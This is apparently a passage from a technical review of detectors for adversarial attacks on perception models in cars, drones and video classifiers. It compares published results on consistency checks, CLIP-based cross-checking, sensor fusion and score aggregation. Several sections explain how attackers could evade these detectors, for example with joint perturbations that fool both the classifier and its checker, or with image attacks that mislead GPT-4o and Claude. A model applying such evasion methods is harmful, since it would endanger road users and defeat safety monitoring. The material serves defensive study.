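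Attacking every 11th frame, about twice a second, still caused hazardous failures. Across all the attack strengths tested, Transfuser had one to three collisions in each of its six runs at this interval. Interfuser hit something or ran a red light in five of its six runs.

The finer differences between the scores are less reliable. Ghost objects did more damage on every fourth frame than on every frame, and strong interference on every fourth frame did no damage. Interfuser scored 100 in three attacked runs but scored lower without an attack, because it drove so cautiously that it ran out of time. One collision with another vehicle cuts the score from 100 to 60, and Sahu and colleagues point out that a slight change in control can alter how the surrounding traffic behaves. Because the tests used a single route, much of the irregularity could be chance.

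### A perfect score on three known attacks

The detector passes its six images (three camera views from each of two frames) through a small convolutional network, which turns each image into 64 numbers. These go to a transformer block, a network layer that combines each item in a list with the others using learned weights. The spatial transformer compares the three cameras' overlapping views, and the temporal transformer compares the two frames. A final layer labels the input as benign or as one of the three attacks. The whole detector has 1.1 million parameters and takes 0.16 milliseconds per decision on a graphics card, well within the 50 milliseconds between the car's frames.

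The classifier scored perfectly on 4,450 test pairs after training on 11,210 pairs from a different simulated route. It raised no false alarms on 1,780 benign pairs, but that sample is too small to rule out a false-alarm rate of one frame in 600. The experiment also assumes that the attacker doesn't know about the detector.

This result is weaker evidence for temporal consistency than it may seem. The data include pairs with an attack on only the current frame, only the previous frame, both or neither, but the label depends only on the current frame. A clean frame followed by an attacked one contains the same jump as an attacked frame followed by a clean one, but the labels differ. Two attacked frames in a row may contain little jump. To label all of these correctly, the network has to recognise what an attack looks like in the current frame. CyberDet, a rival detector that examines images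 one at a time, got 98.1% of the test cases right, so single frames already contained nearly all the information needed.

The test shows that the detector recognises these three distortions on a route it did not train on. It doesn't show how the detector would treat a fourth attack, for which none of its four labels would be correct. *NeuroTrace* (2026) similarly trains an image detector on a mixture of attacks and tests it on each of them. The paper calls this "multi-attack robustness" and says the test does not measure performance on unseen attacks.

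Experiments on single images suggest that a detector can do much worse when the attack or the model under attack differs from those used in training. In *Unleashing the Power of Pre-trained Encoders for Universal Adversarial Attack Detection* (2025), a detector trained on the one-step gradient attack FGSM had a macro-F1 score of 99.3% on other gradient attacks but 84.4% on TIPIM, a different kind of attack. Macro-F1 balances missed attacks against false alarms. Changing the model under attack can matter even more. *Provable Adversarial Detection* (2026) compares several detectors trained on two attacks against one network. On SQ, an attack not used in training, one baseline classified 88% of images correctly when the target was the same network, but only 51% when it was a different one. The paper's own detector fell less, from 93.5% to 87%.

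Sahu and colleagues' data would allow a harder test, in which the detector trains on two of the three attacks and must detect the third. *FeatureLens* (2025) does this for images, with 16 combinations in which the training and test attacks differ. Testing on recordings from real cameras would also be useful, because the simulator's benign frames may contain little motion blur.

Sahu and colleagues used only two frames to save memory and computation, which makes slow perturbations harder to detect. If an attacker fades in a ghost object over 64 frames, up to a change of 4 grey levels out of 255, each pixel changes by one level about every 16 frames. In most pairs of neighbouring frames, the attack therefore doesn't change a given pixel at all, and ordinary sensor noise would easily hide the changes that remain. The detector might still recognise the finished ghost if it resembles the ghosts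 in the training data, but comparing it with the previous frame would help very little.

### Attributions from a drone's guidance network

Another approach is to monitor how the attacked network reaches its decisions. *Robust Adversarial Attacks Detection based on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Hickling, Aouf and Spencer, 2022) studies a simulated drone that steers around obstacles using depth images and the distance and bearing of its goal. The drone completed 97% of flights without attacks and 35% with attacks on the depth images, each lasting five consecutive steps. But the researchers had also switched off a separate obstacle-avoidance aid for the attacked flights, and without that aid the drone completed only 80% of flights even when it wasn't attacked. The attack itself therefore probably accounts for about 45 points of the drop.

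Their detectors take SHAP values as input, which estimate how much each of the drone's inputs contributed to a decision. The method adds the inputs one at a time, records how much each addition changes the output, and averages each input's changes over every possible order. Suppose the drone would turn right at 20 degrees per second based on the depth image alone, left at 10 based on the bearing alone, and right at 14 based on both. The depth image changes the turn by 20 if it comes first and by 24 if it comes second, so its value is 22. Counting left as negative, the bearing's value is −8, and the two values add up to the actual turn of 14. An attack can leave a depth image looking almost the same while changing which parts of it determine the turn, and that change may show up in the SHAP values.

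The first detector is a convolutional network whose input is a SHAP value for every pixel in five successive depth images. It correctly classified 80% of a test set of 1,000 clean and 1,000 attacked states, but computing the SHAP values took between 13 and 21 seconds per step. The second detector is an LSTM, a recurrent network designed to retain information over long stretches. Its input is 48 values per step, over ten steps, from a layer inside the guidance network. It was 90% to 91% accurate and took 0.02 seconds per step.

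This suggests that a short series of coarse attributions can be more useful than a detailed map of every pixel, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of time. The convolutional detector also saw several frames, and it trained on 4,000 states, while the LSTM trained on 15,000 samples of each kind.

Some of the missed attacks may have been harmless. Only about 61% of the perturbations changed the drone's turn substantially, and Hickling and colleagues suggest that the rest may not have altered the SHAP values enough for the first detector to detect them. Lin and colleagues left such failed attacks out of their results, so the detection rates from the two experiments are hard to compare. An attack that builds up through many small steering errors could also go undetected, since each decision would change only slightly.

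False alarms are a more immediate difficulty. If the LSTM's errors are split evenly between clean and attacked steps, it wrongly flags about 10% of clean steps. The drone and detector together can handle about 13 steps a second, so this rate would produce more than one false alarm a second. The published procedure stops the drone at the first alarm, so unless the detector's outputs are pooled over time, the drone would stop almost as soon as it took off.

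### Learning from nominal readings alone

Operators of industrial sensors may have years of nominal readings and no recorded attacks. Abdu-Aguye and Nandakumar (2023), in *Recurrence-based Disentanglement for Detecting Adversarial Attacks on Timeseries Classifiers*, built a detector for this situation. It turns a series into a recurrence plot, a square image whose value at row t and column u is the difference between two readings:

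R(t, u) = |x_t − x_u|

For the readings 5, 7 and 6, the rows of the plot are (0, 2, 1), (2, 0, 1) and (1, 1, 0). Adversarial perturbations appear in such plots as small local marks. The detector uses standard image operations to make two altered copies of the plot, one with small bright marks removed and one with small dark marks filled in. These operations should change a nominal plot very little. The detector then summarises the distribution of values in each of the three plots with two numbers. A one-class support vector machine learns from nominal series which region these six numbers usually occupy, and the detector raises an alarm for any series whose numbers fall outside it.

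Abdu-Aguye and Nandakumar tested this on the 85 datasets that Ismail Fawaz and colleagues had attacked. Against four types of attack, it ranked above an earlier detector that also learned from nominal data. They report the results as ranks, so we can't tell what share of attacks it caught. With its settings, the outlier model treats about 10% of the nominal training series as outliers, so it would probably raise false alarms on new nominal series at a similar rate.

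A further experiment compared the attacks with random noise of the same strength. On two datasets, the noisy series formed a cluster separate from both the nominal and the attacked series. Abdu-Aguye and Nandakumar take this as evidence that the method can distinguish noise from attacks. The six numbers do seem to contain that information, but a model trained only on nominal series would raise an alarm for both clusters, because both lie outside the nominal region.

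A recurrence plot compares every pair of readings, so it contains evidence of slow drift, such as the growing attack on the speed sensors. The detector might still miss the drift, because it changes the plot smoothly and the two image operations respond to small marks. A constant offset cancels completely, as it does in a transition frame.

*ReLATE+* (Kocal, Gungor and colleagues, 2025) looks for perturbations in a signal's frequencies. A Fourier transform measures how strong each frequency is over the whole series, and a wavelet transform also shows when changes occur. For each transform, a detector learns the usual range from clean training data and flags any series that falls too far outside it. The system then calculates the share of series in an incoming dataset that each detector flags, and uses the higher share. It classifies the dataset as clean if that share is below 13%, fully attacked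 if it is above 87%, and partially attacked in between.

The system correctly identified 40 of 42 fully attacked datasets and five of six clean ones. Both errors on attacked datasets involved DeepFool, an attack that searches for the smallest change that will alter a label. On the misclassified clean dataset, a set of recorded human movements, the Fourier detector flagged every series and the wavelet detector flagged none. The system uses the higher of the two detectors' shares of flagged series, so it classified the dataset as fully attacked. This rule protects against a detector that misses attacks, but lets one faulty detector cause a false alarm.

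Smaller perturbations were much harder to detect. When Kocal and colleagues reduced the cap on each change from 0.1 to 0.01, the average detection rate fell from 90–93% to 43–45% for the wavelet detector and from 82–84% to 54–58% for the Fourier detector. Counting the flagged series across a whole dataset partly compensates for this. On the five clean datasets that the system classified correctly, neither detector flagged more than about 12% of the series, so a share of 43% would still stand out, although the system would label the data partially attacked.

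### Which examples to train on

Thakur and Li also trained a version of the transition-frame detector on the two real attacks, which allows a direct comparison between training on real attacks and training on artificial noise.

| Training data | AUC, sparse attack | AUC, dense attack |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Real attacks | 0.934 | 0.998 |
| Noise | 0.976 | 0.941 |

The classifier trained on real attacks did better on the dense attack, while the one trained on noise did better on the sparse attack. A video contains 40 perturbed frames under the dense attack and only nine under the sparse one, so dense examples may have dominated the real-attack training data. The comparison also favours the classifier trained on real attacks, because it was tested on the same two attacks. A third attack, new to both classifiers, would be a fairer test.

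Training on real attacks makes most sense when the likely threats are few and each leaves a distinctive mark, such as the blur caused by sound waves. The detector can then identify the attack as well as raise an alarm, which helps in choosing a remedy. The main risk is that a high score on the attacks used in training may be weak evidence that the detector can catch others.

Artificial noise is easy to generate and requires no access to the model under attack, but it depends on the designer's guess about what attacks look like. Noise drawn separately for every frame resembles a jittery perturbation. To detect slow perturbations, a designer could train on random patterns that drift over a second or more. The detector would then need an input spanning far more than three frames, because transition frames would remove most of the drift from the training examples too.

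Using only nominal data avoids guessing about the attack. *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2026), which proposes a detector for driving cameras, cites the absence of adversarial data and additional training as its reason for focusing on real-time detection. A detector trained only on nominal data can still miss attacks that look ordinary, as the general anomaly detector did with ghost objects. It is also likely to flag fog, faults and any driving conditions missing from its training data. Comparing a clip directly with clean ones, as *USAD* does, can work without a trained video detector. In *USAD*'s tests on two action classes from UCF-101, this caught a somewhat smaller share of sparse attacks than the three-frame rule did, but raised no false alarms.

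A system can also use different data for different stages. Kocal and colleagues rely on clean data to detect attacks, then pass the flagged data to a second classifier trained on seven real attacks. This classifier sorts each attack into one of two groups, one that mostly follows the model's gradients and one that includes DeepFool, and is right about 89% of the time. The system uses the result to choose a replacement model that has withstood similar attacks. If the attack is unfamiliar, the second stage may choose a poor replacement, but the first stage can still detect the attack.

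## Checking the stream against a second source of evidence

If an attack adds the same pattern to every frame, a detector that compares neighbouring frames soon has no clean ones left for comparison. A detector can instead compare the main model's output with a reference from outside those frames. If the attack misleads the main model but not the reference, the mismatch can last as long as the attack does.

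The second source might be another model that reads the same frames, another output of the same perception system, or another sensor. An attacker could in principle manipulate any of these, so the protection each gives depends on how much harder the attack becomes when it must also make the second source wrong in the same way.

### A vision-language model as the reference

CLIP is a vision-language model, which its developers trained on a huge collection of images and captions. It scores how well an image matches a piece of text, so it can label a picture by comparing it with the names of the candidate classes. Mumcu and Yilmaz (2024), in *Multimodal Attack Detection for Action Recognition Models*, used it to check the output of video action classifiers. Their detector, VLAD, works as follows:

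1. The action classifier processes the video and gives each class a probability. Call this list p_a.
2. CLIP scores 32 evenly spaced frames against every class name.
3. VLAD averages the 32 scores for each class.
4. A softmax turns the averages into probabilities, by taking the exponential of each and dividing by the total. Call this list p_c.
5. The detection score α is the mean of the KL divergences in the two directions between p_a and p_c.
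6. VLAD raises an alarm if α exceeds a threshold, which the designer sets at a chosen percentile of the scores of clean videos.

The two divergences combine into one sum over the classes:

α = ½ Σ (p_a − p_c) log(p_a / p_c)

Suppose the classes are archery, juggling and swimming, and the video shows archery. If CLIP's average scores are 2, 1 and 0, their exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, and the values of p_c are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. On the clean video, the classifier gives the classes probabilities of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01. The three classes contribute about 0.06, 0.38 and 0.09 to α, which is 0.52 when the contributions are summed before rounding.

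Mumcu and Yilmaz also tried a one-hot version, which sets p_a to 1 for the predicted class and 0 for the rest. Zeros would make one of the divergences infinite, so the one-hot column below uses 0.001 in place of each zero.

| Classifier's output (archery, juggling, swimming) | α, original probabilities | α, one-hot |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Clean: 0.98, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.52 | 0.94 |
| Confident error: 0.03, 0.03, 0.94 | 2.2 | 3.9 |
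| Hesitant error: 0.30, 0.30, 0.40 | 0.38 | 3.9 |

With the original probabilities, the low-confidence error gets a lower score than the clean video. CLIP's probabilities are also spread out here, so they are closer to those of an unsure classifier than to those of a confident one, even when the unsure classifier's top label is wrong. The one-hot version ignores the classifier's confidence, so α depends only on the probability CLIP assigns to the predicted label.

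### Four attacks on four classifiers

The benchmark uses Kinetics-400, a large collection of human-action videos in 400 classes, and four classifiers: CSN, SlowFast, X3D and MViT. For each classifier, Mumcu and Yilmaz selected between 7,700 and 8,000 videos that it labelled correctly. They used 80% of these to set the threshold and tested on both clean and attacked versions of the other 20%.

Two of the attacks, PGD and FGSM, perturb every frame by following the classifier's gradients, PGD in many small steps and FGSM in one. A third perturbs a single frame, and the fourth, the flickering attack, shifts the colour of whole frames. For comparison, the researchers retested AdvIT, which warps earlier frames to match the current one. They also turned frame shuffling into a detector by measuring how much the classifier's output changes when the frames are reordered. The table gives AUCs averaged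 over the four classifiers.

| Attack | AdvIT | Shuffling | VLAD, original | VLAD, one-hot |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PGD | 0.92 | 0.70 | 0.98 | 0.95 |
| FGSM | 0.45 | 0.61 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| One frame | 0.49 | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.91 |
| Flickering | 0.35 | 0.62 | 0.47 | 0.88 |
| All 16 cases | 0.552 | 0.645 | 0.736 | 0.911 |

One-hot outputs helped most when attacks left the classifier with low confidence in its errors. PGD attacks gave the wrong class an average probability of at least 0.92 on every classifier, and the one-hot version did slightly worse than the original against them. Flickering attacks gave the wrong class an average probability of only 0.06 to 0.39. Confidence doesn't explain everything, because the original version did worst on flickering attacks against MViT, with an AUC of 0.265, even though CSN and SlowFast were less confident in their errors.

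AdvIT's AUC on flickering ranged from 0.25 to 0.54. An AUC of 0.25 means the attacked videos usually looked more consistent than the clean ones. Warping moves pixels without changing their colour, so it probably leaves much of a flicker's effect intact. Reversing the test would raise the AUC of 0.25 to 0.75, but the reversed detector would fail against PGD.

How well shuffling detected attacks depended heavily on the classifier. On MViT, it beat the one-hot version of VLAD against three of the four attacks, but on SlowFast its AUC against PGD was 0.21, falling to 0.06 when the perturbation was at least three times as strong. Hwang and colleagues had used shuffling to restore the correct label on 89% of attacked SlowFast clips, but their perturbations were about half as strong as the standard PGD setting here. Presumably, a strong enough perturbation keeps its effect in any frame order, so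 shuffling changes the output less than it would on a clean clip.

VLAD's AUC hardly changed as the maximum size of the PGD perturbation rose from under 1 grey level to 76. AdvIT did poorly against the weakest perturbations, although Xiao and colleagues had found that it did better on weak ones in object detection.

A stream needs a low false-alarm rate, and at such rates a detector with an AUC of 0.911 may still miss most attacks. If the scores of clean and attacked clips were normally distributed with equal spread, it would catch about 34% of attacks at a false-alarm rate of 1% per clip. The detection rate may be higher with the real distributions, but Mumcu and Yilmaz report AUCs, not detection rates at a fixed threshold.

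The selection of videos also inflates the detector's measured performance. The test uses only clean videos that the classifier labelled correctly, so it leaves out the false alarms that the classifier's ordinary mistakes would cause. Every attack in the test succeeded, and each targeted only the action classifier. Mumcu and Yilmaz acknowledge that a future attack that also fools the vision-language model could evade VLAD.

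CLIP can disagree with an action classifier even without an attack. It scores each frame separately, and the average is the same in any order, so it cannot tell a hand sliding left from one sliding right. Long lists of similar class names probably cause disagreement too. In a small trial with ten classes, the one-hot version had an AUC of 0.99 against PGD and FGSM on MViT, compared with 0.89 for the same combination in the 400-class benchmark.

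VLAD needs no training, and in tests it ran faster than the driving camera's 20 frames a second. It processed 78 frames a second on an old graphics card and 290 on the fastest card tested.

### Misleading the classifier and the checker together

To pass VLAD, an attacker has to raise CLIP's average score for the wrong class that the action classifier reports. In the three-class example, swimming scores 2 points lower than archery on average, or 64 points in total over 32 frames. An attacker who alters only one frame would have to make up all 64 points in that frame, but spreading the perturbation over all the frames means making up only 2 points in each.

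According to *Adversarial Defense in Vision-Language Models* (2026), a perturbation of 1/255 is enough to make CLIP's predictions collapse. Keeping the exact version of CLIP secret would probably not help much. In *X-Transfer Attacks*, Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025) optimised a single pattern, capped at 12/255, against a pool of up to 64 CLIP encoders, concentrating at each step on the ones it had not yet fooled. The pattern also fooled encoders outside the pool and larger models that use CLIP to process images.

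To evade VLAD, the attacker needs a targeted perturbation that pushes both models towards the same wrong label. If both are fooled but the classifier predicts swimming and CLIP predicts juggling, they still disagree and VLAD can raise an alarm.

In *One Surrogate to Fool Them All*, Xu, Dai and colleagues (2025) came close to this with still images. They used CLIP alone to compute one pattern that pushes any image towards a class the attacker names in words. Ordinary classifiers unrelated to CLIP then chose that class in up to 85% of cases on ImageNet and 99% on CIFAR-10. The same method misled GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, two general-purpose models from 2024, in up to 80% of cases. These are the best results from tests on 85 classifiers and several commercial services, so a typical target may be harder to fool. But the attacker needs only the list of class names and a public copy of CLIP, and anyone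 who knows how VLAD works has both.

In *FeatureFool*, Tang, Xiao and colleagues (2025) extracted one pattern from a public action classifier and added it to every frame of a video. It misled two action classifiers on 70% to 74% of videos. Shuffling the frames lowered that only to between 62% and 66%, as expected when every frame carries the same pattern. They also added patterns to 60 clips of violence, crime or pornography and asked two video-language models whether the clips contained such material. The models missed it in 76% and 71% of clips. With a weaker attack the figures were 11% and 13%, so few of these misses would have happened without an attack. The reported image quality implies that the patterns typically changed each pixel by 8 to 10 grey levels, which is not especially faint.

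Tang and colleagues tested the classifiers and the video-language models on separate clips, and their attack does not aim for a particular label. The two kinds of model might therefore make different mistakes on the same clip, and VLAD could detect the difference. *Can You Trust What You See?* (2025) tests object detectors, a video version of CLIP and Gemini 2.0 Flash on the same altered files. Each file combines a video meant for human viewers with a hidden one meant for the AI. If two models both respond to the hidden video, their agreement is not evidence of what a person would see.

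None of these experiments measured the disagreement between an action classifier and CLIP on the same attacked clip, so they don't show how often a joint attack would pass VLAD. The results on still images suggest that an attacker who tried would often succeed. A designer might then need a separate check on CLIP itself. *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* (2026) addresses that problem and assumes an attacker with full access to the CLIP-style model.

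### Two tasks on the same image

A driving system may already run several models on each image. *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* compares an object detector, which draws a box around each object, with an instance segmentation model, which outlines each object's exact shape. Two detections match if their boxes have an IoU above a threshold such as 50% and their labels agree. With M matches among N_det and N_seg detections, the consistency score simplifies to

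C = 2M / (N_det + N_seg)

If the models report ten and twelve objects and nine match, C is 18/22, or 0.82. If an attack makes the object detector report 40 objects, of which five match, C falls to 10/52, or 0.19.

Researchers at the chipmaker Qualcomm attacked 1,000 driving images with perturbations of up to 16/255 and tested 30 pairs of models. Every pair had an AUC above 0.85, and the best reached 0.999. In the best pairs, the models had similar architectures and the attack fooled both rather than just one. In one such pair, an attack on the object detector cut its mean average precision from 30.2 to 0.18 and the segmentation model's from 19.8 to 1.5. But the two models detected different false objects, so their outputs differed even more than when one model stayed accurate.

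To pass this check, an attacker has to make both models output the same false scene. The researchers tried this by adding a term to the attack's objective that rewards agreement between the models.

| Attack | Precision, object detection | Precision, segmentation | Consistency score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 29.8 | 19.8 | 0.91 |
| On object detection only | 0.04 | 7.1 | 0.10 |
| On both models | 0.12 | 0.37 | 0.34 |
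| On both, rewarding agreement | 1.2 | 2.7 | 0.52 |

The consistency score rose to 0.52, still well below the clean average, and the AUC remained 0.95. All these attacks disrupt the whole scene, but an attacker who only wants to hide one pedestrian has an easier task. If both models normally report the same ten objects and the object detector loses one, C is 18/19, or 0.95, which is above the clean average. A score for the whole image would probably miss this attack, so a designer should also check unmatched objects individually.

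The researchers tested an attack on a single object, a printed stop sign designed to fool the object detector. A car with a front camera approached the sign from 50 metres. At 25 and 20 metres, the object detector failed to recognise the sign, but the segmentation model still found it, and the consistency check logged an attack. This is only one demonstration, and few other objects may have been in view.

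The two models together take up 350 megabytes and run at 20 frames a second, just fast enough to keep up with the driving camera. How much they disagree on clean images depends on which models are used. One segmentation model reported large numbers of objects even on clean images, which made it harder to tell clean images from attacked ones. The tests used still images, but the models are compared on each frame separately, so a pattern that covers the whole stream would not gradually reduce the disagreement.

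### An object's label and its motion

*That Person Moves Like A Car* (Man, Muller and colleagues, 2023) compares what an object looks like with how it moves. If an attack makes a car's camera label the vehicle ahead as a person, that "person" is wider than it is tall and moves with traffic at 50 kilometres an hour.

The detector PercepGuard follows each object's bounding box from frame to frame. A small recurrent network predicts the object's class using only the box's position, height and width in each frame. If that class differs from the label given by the camera's object detector, PercepGuard raises an alarm.

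The check needs about five frames. Man and colleagues say this takes 0.17 seconds with a camera that records 30 frames a second, but their data contain only five frames a second, so five frames cover nearly a second of motion. A network trained on such data might not do as well with only 0.17 seconds of motion.

On real driving videos, PercepGuard caught more than 99% of attacks that weren't designed to evade it. To evade it, an attacker must change the shape and movement of the object's bounding box as well as its label. Against attackers who tried this, the detection rate fell to 86% for the largest patches tested, and to 42% when the attacker could alter everything in the image except the sky.

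Adding the car's own speed and the object's relative speed to the network's input makes such attacks harder. A tall, narrow box that keeps the same position relative to the car could be a pedestrian if the car is stationary, but not if the car is moving fast. Man and colleagues tested this version in a simulator against attackers who knew about it and controlled different sensors.

| Sensors under the attacker's control | Attacks detected |
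| --- | --- |
| Camera | 99.4% |
| Camera and lidar | 97.9% |
| Camera and the car's speed sensor | 85.3% |
| All three | 72.7% |

Falsifying the lidar's measurement of relative speed does little to help the attacker, because the network can infer relative speed from how fast the box grows or shrinks. The car's own speed matters more, and interfering with the sensor that measures it requires equipment within a few centimetres of the sensor. The 86% result without speed data came from real videos and the 99.4% result came from simulation, so part of the difference may be due to using simulated rather than real data.

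In road tests, the researchers displayed or projected images and adversarial patches onto the back of a truck. PercepGuard detected 43 of 45 attacks. In the two it missed, both vehicles were moving at two miles an hour, a plausible speed for a pedestrian.

The check requires little computation, since the perception system already produces the boxes. False alarms are a bigger problem. PercepGuard wrongly flagged 5% of objects in the real videos and 8% in the simulator. With ten objects in view and independent errors, a 5% rate gives a 40% chance of at least one false alarm. The rate was 17% when the researchers trained the network in simulation and tested it on real videos. Traffic in another country could also cause false alarms, and a pedestrian on an electric scooter probably could too.

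PercepGuard cannot check an object that the camera system fails to report, so it does not protect against attacks that make objects disappear. It would probably also miss the camouflage designed by Ju and colleagues, because the camouflaged vehicle keeps its correct label and its false drift looks like that of an ordinary vehicle cutting in.

### Agreement between sensors

A different type of sensor is the most independent reference, because a perturbation of the camera's pixels has no effect on the lidar. Sahu and colleagues' detector compares overlapping camera views, but an attacker with access to the data link might alter all the views at once. If the detector checks the cameras against lidar, the attacker needs a second kind of attack and has to coordinate it with the first.

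According to *Cross-Modal Phantom* (2026), an attacker who wants a false object to appear in both camera and lidar must have a line of sight to both sensors, estimate how they are positioned relative to each other, and make the two false signals arrive within the same processing cycle. *SoK* (2026), a review of attacks on vehicle perception, puts the timing tolerance at roughly 10 to 50 milliseconds. At 50 kilometres an hour, the car travels between 14 and 69 centimetres in that time, so a larger timing error would put the object in visibly different positions in the two sensors' data. Both papers propose this coordinated attack but do not measure how often it would succeed, and *SoK* describes attacks on sensor fusion as relatively little studied.

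A camera and a lidar can agree on where an object appears in the image but disagree on its distance. In 2022, the trade magazine Power Systems Design reported that researchers at Duke University had, without being detected, made nearby objects seem closer or farther away than they were. A popular way of protecting lidar worked only at short range. Geometry probably explains this. If an attacker moves lidar points straight towards or away from the camera, they still line up with the same object in the image. The camera can judge distance from apparent size, but this gets harder with range. With a typical lens, a 1.8-metre-wide car might be 90 pixels wide at 20 metres and 45 pixels wide at 40 metres. A 10% error in distance then changes the expected width by about eight pixels at 20 metres but only about four at 40 metres. Stereo cameras, or data from other cars nearby, would give an independent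 measurement of distance.

Sensors also disagree when nobody is attacking them. *Seeing is Deceiving* (2025), a paper on deceiving lidar with mirrors, considers a monitor that flags any object reported by only one sensor. In the dark, a camera may fail to detect a real obstacle that the lidar measures clearly. A naive monitor would classify the obstacle as a phantom, which is worse than a false alarm because the car might then drive into it. The monitor therefore needs a model of how reliable each sensor is in the current conditions, and the paper describes building one without causing too many false alarms as an unsolved problem.

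Small timing differences can cause disagreement too. Suppose the vehicle and an oncoming car are each travelling at 50 kilometres an hour. If the lidar scan is 50 milliseconds older than the camera image, the car will be almost 1.4 metres closer in the image. The designer has to correct for this delay or tolerate errors of that size, and any tolerance lets an attacker make changes within it without failing the check.

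An extra sensor also adds hardware, calibration and maintenance costs, but the right one can show which of the others is correct when they disagree. In both scenarios tested in *Seeing is Deceiving*, a thermal camera showed that the lidar's object was a phantom, because the reported location was no warmer than its surroundings. This check relies on real obstacles differing in temperature from the background, and a car parked overnight may not differ.

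## Combining weak evidence over many frames

A score from a single frame is rarely convincing. PercepGuard wrongly flags 5% of objects in real driving videos, and a gradually growing attack on speed sensors raises the chance of an alarm in any one frame only from 1% to 1.1%. A detector therefore needs a rule for combining many scores into one decision. Some rules use the size of each score, while others use only whether it crossed a threshold. This choice largely determines which attacks the detector misses.

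### Majority vote

Kaur and colleagues use the simplest rule, a vote over photographs of the same traffic sign. Their single-image detector, VisionGuard, brightens the image and runs the classifier on both versions. Brightening tends to weaken the effect of adversarial stickers, so VisionGuard flags the image if the two outputs differ too much. The video version, VisionGuard*, declares the sign attacked if about half or more of the current frame and the T frames before it are flagged. It relies on a tracker to follow the sign from frame to frame.

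Kaur and colleagues prove that the vote is more accurate than a single frame under three conditions. The errors on different frames must be independent, the accuracy p on a single frame must be above 0.5, and the number of earlier frames L must satisfy

L > 2 ln(2/(1 − p)) / (2p − 1)²

For p = 0.9 the formula requires 10 frames, and for p = 0.6 it requires 81. (The paper's examples give half these lengths, which doesn't match its formula.) The condition is sufficient but far from necessary. With independent errors, a vote over just three frames raises accuracy from 0.9 to 0.97, or from 0.6 to 0.65.

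The tests used videos about 12 seconds long of real signs, filmed at 30 frames a second as the camera approached. The table gives the share of frames that VisionGuard* classified correctly.

| Sign | One frame | With 10 earlier frames | With 30 earlier frames | With all earlier frames |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clean stop | 87.4% | 88.6% | 90.4% | 93.0% |
| Clean speed limit | 85.4% | 87.4% | 95.8% | 98.6% |
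| Clean yield | 92.6% | 97.0% | 100% | 100% |
| Attacked stop | 97.3% | 99.8% | 99.8% | 99.8% |
| Attacked speed limit | 95.8% | 97.2% | 97.8% | 97.8% |
| Attacked yield | 86.3% | 89.8% | 90.2% | 83.3% |

Voting helped, but much less than it would have if the errors on clean stop signs were independent. A vote over 11 frames would then have been right more than 99% of the time, but the actual figure was 88.6%. The errors must come in runs or be concentrated in a few videos, as one would expect when the same glare or viewing angle persists for a second.

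The condition that p must exceed 0.5 also matters in practice, because a majority vote amplifies the single-frame detector's more frequent answer even when that answer is wrong. Kaur and colleagues ran the same vote with a rival detector that smooths the image instead of brightening it. That detector recognised only 34% of the frames with an attacked speed-limit sign, and voting over all earlier frames lowered this to 11%.

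### How many votes to require

The theorem's accuracy condition has to hold separately for clean and attacked frames, and a weak attack can easily violate it. Suppose a detector wrongly flags 10% of clean frames and takes a vote over 15 frames with independent errors. It flags 70% of frames under a strong attack and 30% under a weak one.

| Rule | Nominal windows flagged | Strong attack caught | Weak attack caught |
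| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One frame, no vote | 10% | 70% | 30% |
| 8 votes of 15 | 0.003% | 95% | 5% |
| 4 votes of 15 | 5.6% | over 99.9% | 70% |

Requiring a majority makes the detector much better against the strong attack but much worse against the weak one. The weak attack triples the number of flags per window from 1.5 to 4.5, which is still well short of a majority. A threshold of four flags distinguishes the weak attack from no attack most of the time, but it causes more false alarms than requiring a majority.

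A vote also discards information, because a score far above the cut-off counts the same as one barely above it. If the scores are normally distributed, the weak attack shifts each one by 0.76 standard deviations. Adding up the 15 scores would then catch 91% of weak attacks at the same 5.6% false-alarm rate, compared with 70% when requiring four votes. A lower cut-off recovers some of the loss. Setting it at the nominal median, which flags half of all nominal frames, and requiring 11 votes catches 77% of weak attacks, with false alarms in 5.9% of windows.

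In return, the vote is robust to outliers. A pothole that produces a very large score in one frame adds only one vote, but it could push a sum of scores over its threshold by itself.

### Squared residuals over a window

Engineers who monitor physical sensors usually add up scores. Tunga, Murguia and Ruths (2017), in *Tuning Windowed Chi-Squared Detectors for Sensor Attacks*, use the chi-squared score z from a Kalman filter's residuals and sum it over the last ℓ frames:

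w_t = z_t + z_(t−1) + … + z_(t−ℓ+1)

On nominal data the scores are independent, so for m sensors and a window of ℓ frames, w follows a chi-squared distribution with mℓ degrees of freedom. The threshold is derived from this distribution in the same way as for a single frame. However, the false-alarm rate is the fraction of time steps with a false alarm, and successive windows share all but one frame, so false alarms occur in clusters.

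With three sensors and a false-alarm rate of 5%, the threshold is 7.81 for one frame, 21.03 for four frames and 179.58 for 50, or 7.81, 5.26 and 3.59 per frame. As the window grows, the average z needed for an alarm falls towards 3, its mean on nominal data, so a persistent attack must be smaller to go undetected. In simulations of a chemical reactor, Tunga and colleagues confirmed that an attack designed never to trigger the alarm could disturb the process less when the window was longer.

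The longer window is worse at catching a brief attack. In a 50-frame window, the other 49 frames add an average of 147 to the sum, so one perturbed frame needs a z of about 33 to trigger an alarm, compared with 7.81 in a single-frame test.

Squaring also makes small, steady biases hard to detect. The growing attack on the two speed sensors soon shifts both residuals by a constant 0.06 metres per second, which raises the mean of z from 2 to only 2.06. Over 64 frames, w rises by less than a quarter of its standard deviation, and a test with a 1% false-alarm rate detects the attack about 2% of the time. If the detector instead adds the residuals without squaring them, the 64 small biases add up because they have the same sign, while much of the noise cancels. The same attack then shifts the total by almost two standard deviations, and the test detects it 36% of the time.

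### A running total

A fixed window loses power when an attack begins partway through it. The CUSUM test avoids this by restarting its running total whenever the evidence turns against an attack:

S_t = max(0, S_(t−1) + s_t − k)

Here s_t is the frame score and k is an allowance subtracted from each score. The test raises an alarm when S exceeds a threshold h. With k = 0.25 and successive scores of 0.4, −0.3, 1.1 and 0.6, S goes from 0 to 0.15, back to 0, then to 0.85 and 1.20. The low second score cancels the evidence from frame 1, so the sum starts again from frame 3.

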